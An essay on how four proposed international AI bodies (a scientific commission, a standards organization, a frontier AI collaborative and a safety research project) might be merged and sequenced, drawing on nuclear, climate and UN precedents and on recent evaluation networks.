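# How four proposed international AI institutions should be combined and in what order they should be built

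## The four institutions and what each needs from the others

A handful of companies in a few countries build the most capable AI systems, but people almost everywhere can use them, and some will misuse them. A government that regulates only its own companies leaves its citizens exposed to AI built or misused elsewhere. So researchers, companies and politicians have called for international AI bodies, usually modeled on those for aviation safety, nuclear material or climate science.

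*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) drew on those calls to describe four possible bodies. Three of its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, two of the companies that such bodies would oversee. The rest had university affiliations, and one of them also did contract work for OpenAI. The paper aims to start from functions (tasks, considered apart from whoever performs them) instead of organizations. In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, a post on Google DeepMind's website, Ho (2023) argues that analogies with aviation or particle physics are a useful start, but that AI will be unlike either. It makes more sense, in Ho's view, to ask first which benefits and risks need international handling, then which functions those require, and only then which organization could take them on.

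The four proposed institutions would perform eight functions, which fall into two groups. Research and diffusion covers safety research, building agreement on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and spreading access to it. Rulemaking and enforcement covers setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips, data and models. The institutions would divide these functions as follows.

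| Institution | Functions | Models | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI ("Commission") | Build expert agreement on opportunities and risks | Climate panel (IPCC), biodiversity panel (IPBES), ozone assessment panel | Little existing research; political pressure on the experts |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization ("Governance Organization") | Set standards; help states apply them; possibly monitor compliance and control inputs | Civil aviation (ICAO), nuclear energy (IAEA), money laundering (FATF) | Getting states to take part; keeping up with the technology; deciding which systems to cover |
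| Frontier AI Collaborative ("Collaborative") | Acquire or develop frontier AI; spread access | Gavi and the Global Fund (health), IAEA nuclear fuel bank, the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 | Dual-use technology (usable for good or harm); weak infrastructure and training in recipient countries |
| AI Safety Project ("Safety Project") | Conduct technical safety research | CERN (particle physics), ITER (fusion) | Access to companies' models; drawing researchers away from those companies |

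Ho and colleagues also rated each function against four goals: spreading beneficial technology, harmonizing regulation, making AI development and use safe, and managing geopolitical risk. The four institutions' functions did not rate equally well. Building agreement and setting standards each received a "yes" on two goals. Developing frontier AI received three "maybes" and no "yes", and safety research, the Safety Project's only function, received a single "maybe".

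Ho and colleagues leave open whether the four bodies should be new or should grow out of existing ones, and whether other groupings of functions would work better. They mention that some of the four could share an organization, and in their conclusion they decline to argue that their "institutional grouping is the most promising". The literature review *International AI institutions* groups the functions differently. It puts norm-setting bodies such as the standards organization ISO in one category and policy coordinators such as ICAO in another, whereas Ho and colleagues give both kinds of work to the Governance Organization.

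Ho's paper does not propose an order of construction either. It calls the four models "complementary", which does not help a government decide where to begin. Two remarks come close to advice. The first is that agreement among a representative group of experts "could be a promising first step" towards more confidence in predicting and responding to technological trends, which is a weaker claim than that the Commission should come first. The second is that smaller groups of states may have to deal with urgent risks at the start. Governments have since gone ahead without a plan of this kind. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists a network of national bodies that tests models jointly, a UN scientific panel and a World AI Cooperation Organization.

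### What each body would draw from the others

The dependencies between the institutions could still help determine the order in which to build them. If one cannot work until another exists, that is a reason to build the other first.

The Governance Organization's need for the Commission is the clearest of these dependencies. States will not readily adopt costly standards against a danger they do not believe in. Ho and colleagues say that broad agreement about the risks may bring states in, and that adoption will be difficult without it. But they add that agreement "among frontier AI states at least" might be enough, meaning the few countries whose companies develop the most capable systems. That is much easier to achieve, since a few governments can reach a common view without a worldwide scientific body. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), a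 follow-up with three of the same authors, makes the dependence weaker still. Its scheme also has to wait for international consensus about minimum standards, but it treats the structure of the organization as a separate matter, which states could settle within six months of a summit.

The Commission also faces a shortage of research on the risks of advanced AI. Ho and colleagues note that such research was scarce, while a recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 scientific papers. They suggest that the Commission organize conferences, publish research agendas and write a common conceptual framework. The Safety Project looks like a better source of this research, because its staff would study dangerous capabilities and ways of testing for them. This link is an inference, since Ho and colleagues say only that the two institutions would pair well. The Safety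 Project would also meet only part of the need. The Commission is supposed to assess how AI affects development, how its benefits spread and how regulation affects innovation, and a technical safety laboratory would have little to contribute on those questions.

The Safety Project in turn needs models to study. The paper proposes getting them through agreements with leading developers, who have reason to refuse because a visiting researcher might copy a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work), imitate the model from its outputs, or learn how to rebuild it. The seriousness of these risks depends on the research. Researchers can test a model for dangerous behaviour over an ordinary online connection while the model stays on the company's servers. To study a model's internal mechanisms, they need the weights, but perhaps not those of the newest model.

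The Collaborative might be able to provide the models instead. Ho and colleagues write that its technology could give experts a head start in studying threats, and that it would probably do safety research itself. The idea that it should also supply models to a separate Safety Project is again an inference, and it holds only if the Collaborative trains its own systems and so has weights to share. If it buys access from companies, which Ho and colleagues also allow, it can pass on only what the contract permits, and the Safety Project would still have to negotiate for access, now through an intermediary.

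The Collaborative depends on the Commission and the Governance Organization. Its members need to understand the risks well to decide what they can safely distribute, and the Commission could help with that. It also needs recipient countries to have adequate rules, because developers may not want to export to countries without them. The paper gives this as one reason for the Governance Organization to help states meet its standards, since doing so makes greater access possible.

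The four institutions depend on one another in a circle. The Safety Project needs models from the Collaborative, the Commission needs research from the Safety Project, the Governance Organization needs agreement from the Commission, and the Collaborative relies on the Governance Organization for recipients it can trust. Most of these needs don't have to be fully met at the start, since a Commission can begin with little evidence and a Safety Project with limited access to models. The harder problem is that the Collaborative and the Governance Organization also depend directly on each other.

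### Access and rules, each waiting for the other

The two halves of this loop appear in separate sections of the paper. To get states to join the Governance Organization, Ho and colleagues suggest making access to AI technology conditional on taking part, with the Collaborative as a possible source of that technology. To keep the Collaborative from spreading dangerous systems, they suggest that it may have to make participation in a governance regime "the precondition for membership". They do not mention that each suggestion assumes the other body exists.

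Once both bodies exist, limiting access to regime members serves both without contradiction. It gives the Governance Organization a reward to offer and the Collaborative a safeguard. The IAEA's fuel bank, one of the paper's models for the Collaborative, has such a rule. The bank holds low-enriched uranium, the material for power-reactor fuel, for states that cannot get it elsewhere. The IAEA's published criteria require a state to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in place, and the agency's latest safeguards report must have found no diversion of declared nuclear material. The bank can apply that test because inspectors already produce the findings. A Collaborative founded before any Governance Organization would have no such findings to consult.

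The difficulty, then, lies in building the institutions, and it has come up before. The Atomic Development Authority, another of the paper's models, was to hold and manage all dangerous atomic activities. The American report behind it proposed negotiating the plan as a whole and carrying it out in stages, but left the timing and sequence of the stages vague. Both became a major point of dispute between East and West, and the negotiations had failed by the end of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the failure was overdetermined, given the two powers' mistrust and conflicting interests, so the vague sequence was not the only cause.

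### One state's decision

A small worked example shows where the loop binds. The reasoning from here on is inference, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose a middle-income state with a small AI industry would lose 5 units by joining the Governance Organization, because it must staff a regulator, admit inspectors and hold back some projects at home. It would also gain 2 units, mostly from technical help. The regime makes the state safer whether or not it joins, so the comparison excludes this benefit. Access through the Collaborative is worth 6 units more than what the state could buy on the open market.

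If both bodies are in place and only members get access, the state joins, because joining yields 2 + 6 − 5 = 3 and staying out yields 0.

Now suppose only the Governance Organization exists. Joining yields 2 − 5 = −3, so the state stays out. The founders can promise access later, but the state will discount the promise. If it puts the chance of delivery at *p*, it will join only if 2 + 6*p* − 5 is at least 0, that is, if *p* is at least one half. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) gives grounds for doubt, warning that frontier states could renege and that a country which had planned on the benefits could end up more dependent than before. If a broken promise would leave the state a further 2 units worse off, the chance of delivery has to be at least five in eight.

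Suppose instead that only the Collaborative exists. If it insists on regime membership, no state qualifies, because there is no regime. If it waives the condition, the state gets its 6 units and gives up nothing in return. When the Governance Organization opens some years later, the Collaborative can cut off a state that has only online access, so that state faces the original choice between 3 and 0, and joins. But the Collaborative cannot recall weights it has handed over, so a state that has them compares 3 units inside the regime with the 6 it already holds outside, and stays out. Distributing weights early would therefore remove the incentive that the Governance Organization was relying on to get states to join.

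Frontier states, as suppliers, face the same problem. Before contributing valuable and possibly dangerous technology to the Collaborative, they would want the recipients to be under some form of oversight.

Economists have studied this structure in environmental treaties, where a country can enjoy cleaner air without paying for it. Carraro and Siniscalco (1995), in *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, built a model in which an unstable environmental agreement becomes stable when negotiators tie it to cooperation on research. Carraro and Marchiori (2003), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, give the condition for a linked agreement with *c* members to hold together:

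$$P_a(c) + P_t(c) \ge Q_a(c-1) + Q_t(c-1)$$

*P* is a member's payoff and *Q* is an outsider's. The subscript *a* marks the agreement whose benefits reach everyone (here, the safety regime), and *t* marks the one whose benefits members can keep for themselves (here, the Collaborative). The right-hand side uses *c* − 1 because a country that leaves becomes an outsider to a group with one fewer member. In the example, the state would gain 3 units by leaving the regime but lose 6 by giving up the Collaborative, so it stays.

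The formula also shows that anything that raises *Q<sub>t</sub>*, the outsider's share of the benefits, weakens the incentive to join. Commercial AI may do this. Dennis and colleagues note that the main chatbots were already available in most countries, and they list redundancy among the objections to benefit sharing. Carraro and Marchiori find another drawback: linkage may raise the number of countries in the public-good agreement while lowering the number that cooperate on the linked one. For the Collaborative, that would mean turning away some of the underserved countries it is supposed to help. Their model is limited here because it assumes identical countries, while frontier states and recipients differ greatly. It also assumes that both agreements are on offer at once, which is impossible for a government that founds one body before the other.

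The Governance Organization has ways to attract members other than offering the Collaborative's AI models. The case studies in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) found that agreements often offer participants clear benefits for joining or remaining. Trager and colleagues would have states refuse imports that embody AI from jurisdictions without international certification. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would reserve advanced AI chips for countries whose regulation an international agency has certified. The import ban would put little pressure on other states until some large economies had adopted it, and Belfield concedes that the case for a chip-based regime would weaken if progress stopped depending on huge concentrations of computing power. Still, either could substitute for what the Collaborative would offer. The Collaborative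 would have more trouble replacing the Governance Organization, because even if it wrote limits on use into its own contracts, as the fuel bank does, someone would still have to check that recipients kept to them.

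## Which of the four could share one organization

When one institution depends on another, merging them can remove the need to negotiate. If the Commission and the Safety Project were one body, for example, the people writing the assessments would not have to bargain with the people running the experiments. But a merger can also put people who should check each other under the same director. In their one paragraph on combining the four institutions, Ho and colleagues make two suggestions, both involving the Safety Project, and discuss no drawbacks.

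### The Commission and the Safety Project

Ho and colleagues call the Commission and the Safety Project "an obvious pairing" and see two ways to combine them. The Commission could do research to supplement its summaries of others' findings. Or the Safety Project could write summaries as it does research and gradually become the body that builds agreement.

The best argument for this merger is that both bodies need the same few experts and the Commission would otherwise have little to summarize. *International AI institutions*, by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, cites two criticisms of copying the IPCC. One is that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments preceded the IPCC, and AI has no such base. The other is that climate scientists have rich data, while researchers who study digital technologies often can't get the data they need. A Commission with its own laboratory,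 computing power and access to models could fill some of these gaps. If governments wanted to know whether a new model could help an amateur make a pathogen, its staff could test the model instead of waiting for others to publish results.

The main objection is that such a body would assess its own research. The IPCC does no research of its own. Its authors sometimes assess their own papers, but they work for many institutions, and no single laboratory's reputation depends on the result. A merged body would embarrass itself by publishing a finding that its laboratory's tests had missed a danger. Its assessors might also give more space to dangers that their colleagues know how to measure, and less to the Commission's other subjects, such as economic development.

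Companies would also have leverage over the merged body, because the Safety Project gets its models from them. A company that disliked an assessment could be slow to renew access. Independent evaluators already worry about this kind of pressure. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, calls for outside experts working within AI companies to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the companies, and accept no reward that depends on their findings. A publicly funded laboratory could easily refuse money, but continued access to models is also a reward, and the laboratory could not do its work without it.

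Membership is another obstacle to merging the Commission and the Safety Project, though Ho and colleagues do not make this connection. They want broad geographic representation in the Commission's main decision-making bodies. But they expect the Safety Project to start with the American and British governments, leading AI companies and civil society groups, and they suggest restricting its membership to protect the models. If the Commission added a laboratory, its members would include many governments that companies might not trust with their systems. If the Safety Project turned into a Commission, it would have better access to those systems, but the states it had left out would have little reason to believe its assessments.

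### The Safety Project inside the Collaborative

Ho and colleagues also suggest that the Collaborative, which would probably do safety research anyway, could absorb more resources and become "a world-leading Safety Project".

Combining the Safety Project with the Collaborative would ease both of the Safety Project's main obstacles, provided the Collaborative trains its own frontier models. Researchers would have the weights and computing power on site, and they would work next to the people building the systems, where Ho and colleagues think safety research may go best. They could get a training run changed while it was under way, whereas a separate laboratory could only send developers a report.

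Putting the Safety Project inside the Collaborative would create a conflict of interest, because members would be paying the Collaborative to deliver AI. Extra testing would delay delivery, and chips used for safety research would be unavailable for training or for serving users. The person deciding how to split the chips would also answer for late delivery. AI companies already face this conflict, and a separate Safety Project is appealing partly because it would avoid it. The safety researchers would also come to know the Collaborative's own models best, even if companies had built stronger and more dangerous ones.

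Ho and colleagues mention that safety researchers at AI companies could hold dual appointments or advisory roles at the Safety Project. The same arrangement would work with the Collaborative and would provide some of the closeness of a merger while keeping the organizations separate.

### Promoting a technology and policing it

Ho and colleagues link the Collaborative to the Governance Organization through incentives but do not propose merging them. A merger looks attractive because each needs the other to exist first, and a single treaty could give every member both access and obligations on the same day.

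The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had this double mandate from the start. It helps states use nuclear technology for civilian purposes, and it applies safeguards, the accounting and inspections that show whether nuclear material has gone into weapons. At first the safeguards were a condition of the agency's own help. The two halves of the bargain took effect over several decades:

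| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1957 | States found the IAEA |
| 1961 | The agency adopts its first safeguards document |
| 1968 | States adopt the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives the agency a leading role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons |
| 1997 | The Additional Protocol strengthens the agency's powers of verification |
| 2019 | The agency's fuel bank receives its uranium |

The IAEA's founding treaty covered both sharing nuclear technology and inspecting its use, but the two tasks did not start together. The agency had no detailed safeguards rules for its first four years, and it lacked the powers in the Additional Protocol for its first forty. *International AI institutions* warns that AI may move too fast for such a gradual build-up. A merged AI body could face the same gap, with members pressing for access while inspectors were still writing their rules.

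The fuel bank came last, although pooling nuclear fuel was one of the original ideas. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that governments give uranium from their stockpiles to an international agency, which would store it and put it to peaceful use. The IAEA's statute allows for this. But states with uranium preferred to supply other countries directly, which brought them customers and influence, and the agency never became an important supplier. An earlier and more ambitious plan, the Atomic Development Authority of 1946, was never carried out.

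Companies and governments with frontier AI have the same reasons to deal with customers directly, so a merged body might have little to offer. The IAEA did not need to supply fuel itself to secure inspections, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its members to supply nuclear material or specialized equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply. A state that wanted to buy from them had to accept inspections. Belfield's plan to reserve chips for certified countries would work the same way, so the Governance Organization would not need to own a Collaborative.

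The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige its five recognized nuclear powers to accept safeguards on their own material. This gap would matter more for AI, because a body built on the same terms would inspect the countries receiving AI but not the frontier states, where the danger would be greatest.

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a double mandate to promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. The two jobs could conflict because stricter safety rules made reactors more expensive. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, engineers from the AEC's own laboratories questioned whether its rules for emergency cooling systems were adequate. In 1974 Congress voted to abolish the AEC and split its work between a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a separate administration for research and development. Congress also gave the new regulator a research office so that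 it could check safety claims itself.

The hearings are also relevant to the Safety Project. The AEC's engineers were as close to developers as a Safety Project inside the Collaborative would be, and their doubts still met resistance within the agency.

One likely reason the IAEA has kept its double mandate while the AEC lost its own is that the IAEA decides much less. The AEC decided whether the plants it was promoting could open, whereas the IAEA does not license the reactors it helps states to use. As Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, the IAEA also cannot punish a state that breaks the rules. It inspects, evaluates the evidence and reports to the UN Security Council and its members.

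A combined AI body would be closer to the IAEA if it arranged access to other organizations' models and checked that recipients followed the rules. If it trained frontier models and also set their safety standards, it would be judging its own work, as the AEC did.

### Other ways to divide the work

Maas and Villalobos sort proposals for AI institutions into seven models: scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building and norm-setting, coordination of policy, enforcement, emergency response, joint research, and distribution of benefits. In these terms, the Governance Organization already combines norm-setting, coordination and possibly enforcement. None of the four institutions covers emergency response. The Governance Organization would be the best place for it, by analogy with the IAEA, which runs an emergency centre that shares information in a nuclear crisis.

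The review also lists four hybrids as subjects for further research, without recommending any. One, a scientific consortium, would do most of the work of the Commission and the Safety Project and also share scientific benefits. Another would control access as well as exports and the spread of dangerous AI, much like a merged Governance Organization and Collaborative. A third would add monitoring to a regulator's work, which Ho and colleagues' Governance Organization may do anyway. The last would build scientific and political consensus in one forum, which is hard to reconcile with Ho and colleagues' view that the Commission needs a clear buffer between its experts and policymakers.

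In early 2025 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for separate research and monitoring bodies, the first like CERN and the second like the IAEA. Wasil's article explains that the first would need the second because proposals of this kind allow certain research on advanced AI only inside the joint laboratory, so someone has to detect unauthorized projects elsewhere. Hassabis has acknowledged how hard that would be. In remarks quoted by New Savanna (2026), a personal blog, he said of a possible pause in AI development that "it's no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

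Hassabis's more recent plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), proposes an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organization for US brokerage firms. Companies would at first volunteer their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them to enter the US market. The body would develop its first tests in consultation with the companies and later write its own, which the companies would not see in advance. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger warranted it. Hassabis hopes the body would be a starting point for international standards.

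The essay mentions neither CERN nor the IAEA, but Hassabis had privately compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story relayed by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (2026). In August he moved from chief executive of Google DeepMind to chairman, and the Cyprus Mail reported that he was using the change to press for independent oversight (*From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table*, 2026). In Dublin on 14 October he again called for some kind of international body to set standards (ABC Color, *Google DeepMind pide estándares internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro*, 2026).

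Hassabis's plan in effect combines the Governance Organization with the part of the Safety Project that works out how to test models. Ho and colleagues do not mention this combination, but Congress set a precedent for it when it gave the nuclear regulator a research office. A standard is hard to apply without a reliable test, and a regulator that depends on companies for its tests cannot easily tell when those tests are too lenient.

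The plan's weakness is that most of its funding would probably come from industry. Hassabis would put independent experts on the board, and the federal government would oversee the body, but it would still rely on money from the companies it tests, one of which Hassabis helps to lead. Other governments may object that the body would give them standards without necessarily giving them a vote. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) found that Hassabis and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI all wanted the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach.

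### Joint testing without a central laboratory

Governments already do some of the Safety Project's work together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024, connects government bodies that test advanced AI. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government said the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. A 2026 post by the UK's institute, AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States.

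The network compares methods and runs joint tests. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes one exercise in which the UK, Singapore and Japan led tests of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks using tools. The members looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

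In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to best practice, NAAIMES (2026), written for independent evaluators. It covers how to choose benchmarks, how to make results comparable and how to draw out a model's full abilities, since a careless test can make a model look less capable than it is. Much remains unsettled. After the San Diego meeting in December 2025, AISI reported agreement that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but no agreement on how.

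Ho and colleagues define safety research as understanding and evaluating dangerous characteristics, developing training methods that reduce risky behaviour, and finding ways to deploy systems safely. The network concentrates on evaluation, which is perhaps a third of that work. Individual members go further. The UK institute, for example, also funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. But the network has no shared laboratory or large pool of computing power for work that no member could afford alone. Its members also answer to their own governments. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, wrote that its AI centre would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

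The network does show that governments can develop common tests without first agreeing on a treaty or a site, and without relocating researchers. It has also begun to address how much to publish, a problem any merged research body would face. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should explain their purpose and methods openly but withhold details that would help someone misuse a model, such as test questions about biological weapons. A Commission could use results published on those terms without running the laboratory itself.

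### Which mergers hold up

The best-supported merger, which Ho and colleagues leave out, would give the Governance Organization its own staff to develop and run tests. The organization would need funding that companies cannot withdraw, such as public money or a compulsory levy. Research on training methods can stay elsewhere, because a regulator that had invented a technique might be slow to find fault with it.

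The Commission and the Safety Project could share researchers, computing power and a program of studies. The case for a full merger is weaker. People outside the Safety Project should choose the Commission's assessors, and the assessors should be free to publish criticism of the Project's work. The Commission would also need enough other sources of evidence to continue its assessments if a company refused to cooperate.

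Putting the Safety Project inside the Collaborative makes sense only if the Collaborative trains frontier models. Even then, the safety researchers would need a protected budget, and an outside body would have to decide whether each model was safe to release. The Governance Organization is the obvious choice for that role, so it could not be part of the merger.

The Collaborative and the Governance Organization could be combined if the Collaborative only arranges access to models built elsewhere, inspections are working before it distributes anything it cannot take back, and the rules cover frontier states. If the Collaborative builds frontier models, the two should stay separate.

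Where the case for merging is close, starting with separate bodies is safer because an international merger is hard to undo. Congress was able to break up the AEC with one law, but two-thirds of the IAEA's members have to ratify any amendment to its statute, and a 1999 amendment to enlarge the agency's board had still not taken effect by 2025. Separate bodies can share staff by contract, or work through a small coordinating office like the one proposed in the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), and can end either arrangement without rewriting a treaty.

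## The case for building scientific agreement first

The coordinating office was one of seven recommendations from the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, whose September 2024 report is the fullest statement of the case for starting with the Commission. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened the group of about 40 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society in October 2023. The group was invited in its terms of reference to recommend the functions, form and timeline of a new international AI agency, but it decided against recommending one for the time being. It argued that governments should build a common understanding of the science, use it to find common ground on policy, and consider an agency with inspection powers only if the risks become more serious.

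The Advisory Body concluded from the history of climate change, aviation, nuclear power and finance that governments need a shared scientific understanding of a problem before they will accept a common response. A second reason is that much fundamental AI research has moved into private companies, so most governments know less than the firms they may want to regulate. A public panel would narrow that gap. Its annual survey of risks would shape the agenda for talks between governments, and other bodies would draw on its account of the state of the art for technical standards and training programmes.

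### Seven recommendations and four institutions

The recommendations cover about half of what Ho and colleagues' four institutions would do.

| Recommendation | What it would do | Closest of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Report each year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks | Commission |
| Policy dialogue | Let all governments compare their rules and share news of serious AI incidents | Governance Organization |
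| Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards, and find gaps | Governance Organization |
| Capacity development network | Link centres that offer training, computing power and data | Collaborative |
| Global fund | Help pay for computing power, data and models where countries lack them | Collaborative |
| Data framework | Develop common principles for the data used to train AI | Governance Organization, in part |
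| AI office | Support the other six | None |

The panel closely matches the Commission. The dialogue and the standards exchange cover only the voluntary part of the Governance Organization's role, since neither could impose requirements on governments or check what they did.

The network and the fund would spread access without developing frontier AI. The Advisory Body envisioned a "relatively modest" fund that would pay for training small and medium-sized models, such as ones that advise farmers in their own language. It declined to promise computing power that "even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire".

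The list includes no equivalent of the Safety Project. The panel "would not necessarily conduct its own research". The fund could pay for testing tools, but no institution would have the job of making advanced AI safer. Under this plan, the panel would have to summarize the research that companies, universities and national institutes chose to do.

### An office instead of an agency

The AI office would sit in the UN Secretariat, report to the Secretary-General and borrow some of its staff from UN agencies. It would recruit and support the panel, run the dialogue and help start the standards exchange and the capacity network. One office would cost less than a separate secretariat for each body and could use the UN's existing funding and administrative arrangements. It would provide some of the benefits of a merger without putting the panel's scientists under the same management as the people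 distributing money.

The Advisory Body preferred an office to an agency because it wanted something governments could achieve within a year. The office's many possible first-year tasks include starting discussions of risk thresholds and safety frameworks across jurisdictions, defining how the fund would work, and aiming to have the first projects funded within six months. The Advisory Body therefore applies "science first" mainly to binding powers, and does not ask governments to wait for the panel's findings before starting other work.

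*The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), by Global Partners Digital, objects that a central office, probably in New York, could be more closed than the existing spread of UN forums, which gives outside groups many ways to take part. Global Partners Digital promotes human rights in digital policy and had supported the Advisory Body's work.

### From soft functions to hard ones

A seven-step scale that the Advisory Body carried over from its interim report shows the order of construction more clearly. It ranks functions by institutional hardness, roughly how much authority each one needs. The right-hand column below adds Ho and colleagues' institutions, which are not in the original scale.

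| Step | Function | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (softest) | Scan the horizon and build scientific consensus | Commission |
| 2 | Make rules compatible and align them with international norms | Governance Organization |
| 3 | Mediate between standards and between safety frameworks | Governance Organization |
| 4 | Ease development and use, including liability rules and cross-border training and testing of models | Mostly the Collaborative |
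| 5 | Collaborate on data, computing power and talent for development goals | Collaborative |
| 6 | Report and review one another's conduct | Governance Organization |
| 7 (hardest) | Elaborate norms and secure compliance and accountability | Governance Organization |

On this scale the Governance Organization is in effect two institutions, one that governments could start almost at once and another that they would build last. Access comes in between, before anyone checks compliance. If the Collaborative hands out powerful models at that stage, states would have less reason to accept inspections later. The risk is lower with the small models the fund would support, but the fund would also give states little reason to join a strict regime.

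GPD wanted international bodies to be able to monitor risks and harmonize standards before anyone facilitated access, which is close to the scale's order. It complained that the final report had abandoned the interim report's principle that "form follows function", along with the aim of a roadmap for when to introduce each function, and had settled for filling gaps in the existing patchwork. The criticism is fair on timing. The scale shows which functions need more authority, but the final report sets no dates for its steps and proposes to start work on access and standards together.

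Drawing on its consultations, the Advisory Body gave three reasons to wait on monitoring and enforcement. Both would require treaty obligations first, nobody had yet made the case for them, and governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organization.

The point about treaties is sound for enforcement, since an inspector needs a rule to inspect against. But it is a reason to start negotiating a treaty, which the report does not recommend. The point is also weaker for step 6. The report praises the Financial Action Task Force, whose members review one another's controls on money laundering without a treaty, and a poor rating from it damages a country's reputation.

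The other two reasons were about opinion in 2024, which was divided even then. Some of those the Advisory Body consulted asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth". Governments have since become far more interested in AI. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that the president of the General Assembly counted 128 delegations that raised AI in the annual debate of September 2026, up from five in 2022. A speech is poor evidence that a government would pay for inspectors or admit them, but lack of interest no longer explains why there is no agency.

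### When to reconsider

The Advisory Body named three developments that could justify moving towards an agency: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain; the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state; and signs of "superintelligence". Whether AI has since crossed any of these thresholds is disputed. Its report gives no test for them and assigns no one to declare that one has been crossed. Governments would decide whether to begin a formal process.

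The paper also concedes the main objection to its plan, which is that AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque, so governments that wait until a danger is visible may act too late. It proposes monitoring to reduce this risk. The panel could commission research on whether the world needs an agency, and governments could use the dialogue to tell one another about AI incidents too big for existing agencies.

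The mandate that governments adopted includes neither task. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel is to produce one report a year, plus thematic briefs if it sees a need, and the report must be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive". The list of topics for the dialogue does not mention incidents, and both bodies must leave out military AI. The panel can still describe a growing danger, but it is not instructed to watch for the three thresholds, and its annual report could not recommend creating an agency even if the panel saw one crossed.

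### How long the climate sequence took

Climate change is the precedent that the Advisory Body leans on most. The dates fit its order:

- **1988:** Governments create the IPCC.
- **1990:** The IPCC publishes its first assessment.
- **1992:** Governments adopt a framework convention, without binding limits on emissions.
- **1997:** The Kyoto Protocol sets binding targets for industrialized countries.
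- **2005:** The protocol takes effect, without the United States, then the largest emitter.

The General Assembly created the UN Scientific Panel in 2025. At the same pace, governments would adopt a framework convention on AI in 2029 and binding targets in 2034, which would take effect in 2042. Few people who worry about advanced AI think they have that long. In May 2024, 74% of the experts who answered a survey for the Advisory Body expected technical change in AI to speed up over the next 18 months.

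A faster panel would not shorten the sequence by much. The IPCC needed only two years to produce its first assessment, and governments then spent seven more agreeing on the Kyoto targets. Most of the delay came from bargaining over who should bear the costs, which better science could inform but not settle. The Advisory Body regards climate policy as a warning as well as a model, writing that the world recognized the need for collective action "only belatedly".

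Governments acted faster to protect the ozone layer, and in a different order. In 1987 they agreed on binding cuts to ozone-destroying chemicals while scientists were still working out what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The standing assessment panels, one of Ho and colleagues' models for the Commission, came later, under the treaty. Governments had earlier international scientific assessments to draw on, but they needed much less than full scientific agreement to act, and they had to constrain only a small industry. Frontier AI also comes from a few companies, but it is far more valuable to them than refrigerants were to chemical firms.

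### The panel and the dialogue

Governments built the scientific body first, or at least alongside a forum for discussing its work. In September 2024 they agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, to create a scientific panel and a dialogue. The General Assembly settled the terms in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or employer. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that there were more than 2,600 candidates.

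The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of Ho's co-authors in 2023, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also describes a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence to act well but may be too late once the evidence is clear.

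Bengio was blunter in remarks quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), saying that science cannot yet rule out catastrophic harm from more capable AI, whether the AI acts by itself or is misused. In its first report, the panel warned that conclusive evidence may come too late. A government that accepts this warning has a reason to begin on rules now rather than wait for scientific agreement.

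The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, less than a week after the report came out, so delegates had little time to absorb it. The Dialogue's main advantage is that all member states can take part, along with companies, researchers and civil society. When the Advisory Body examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN in 2024, it found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none.

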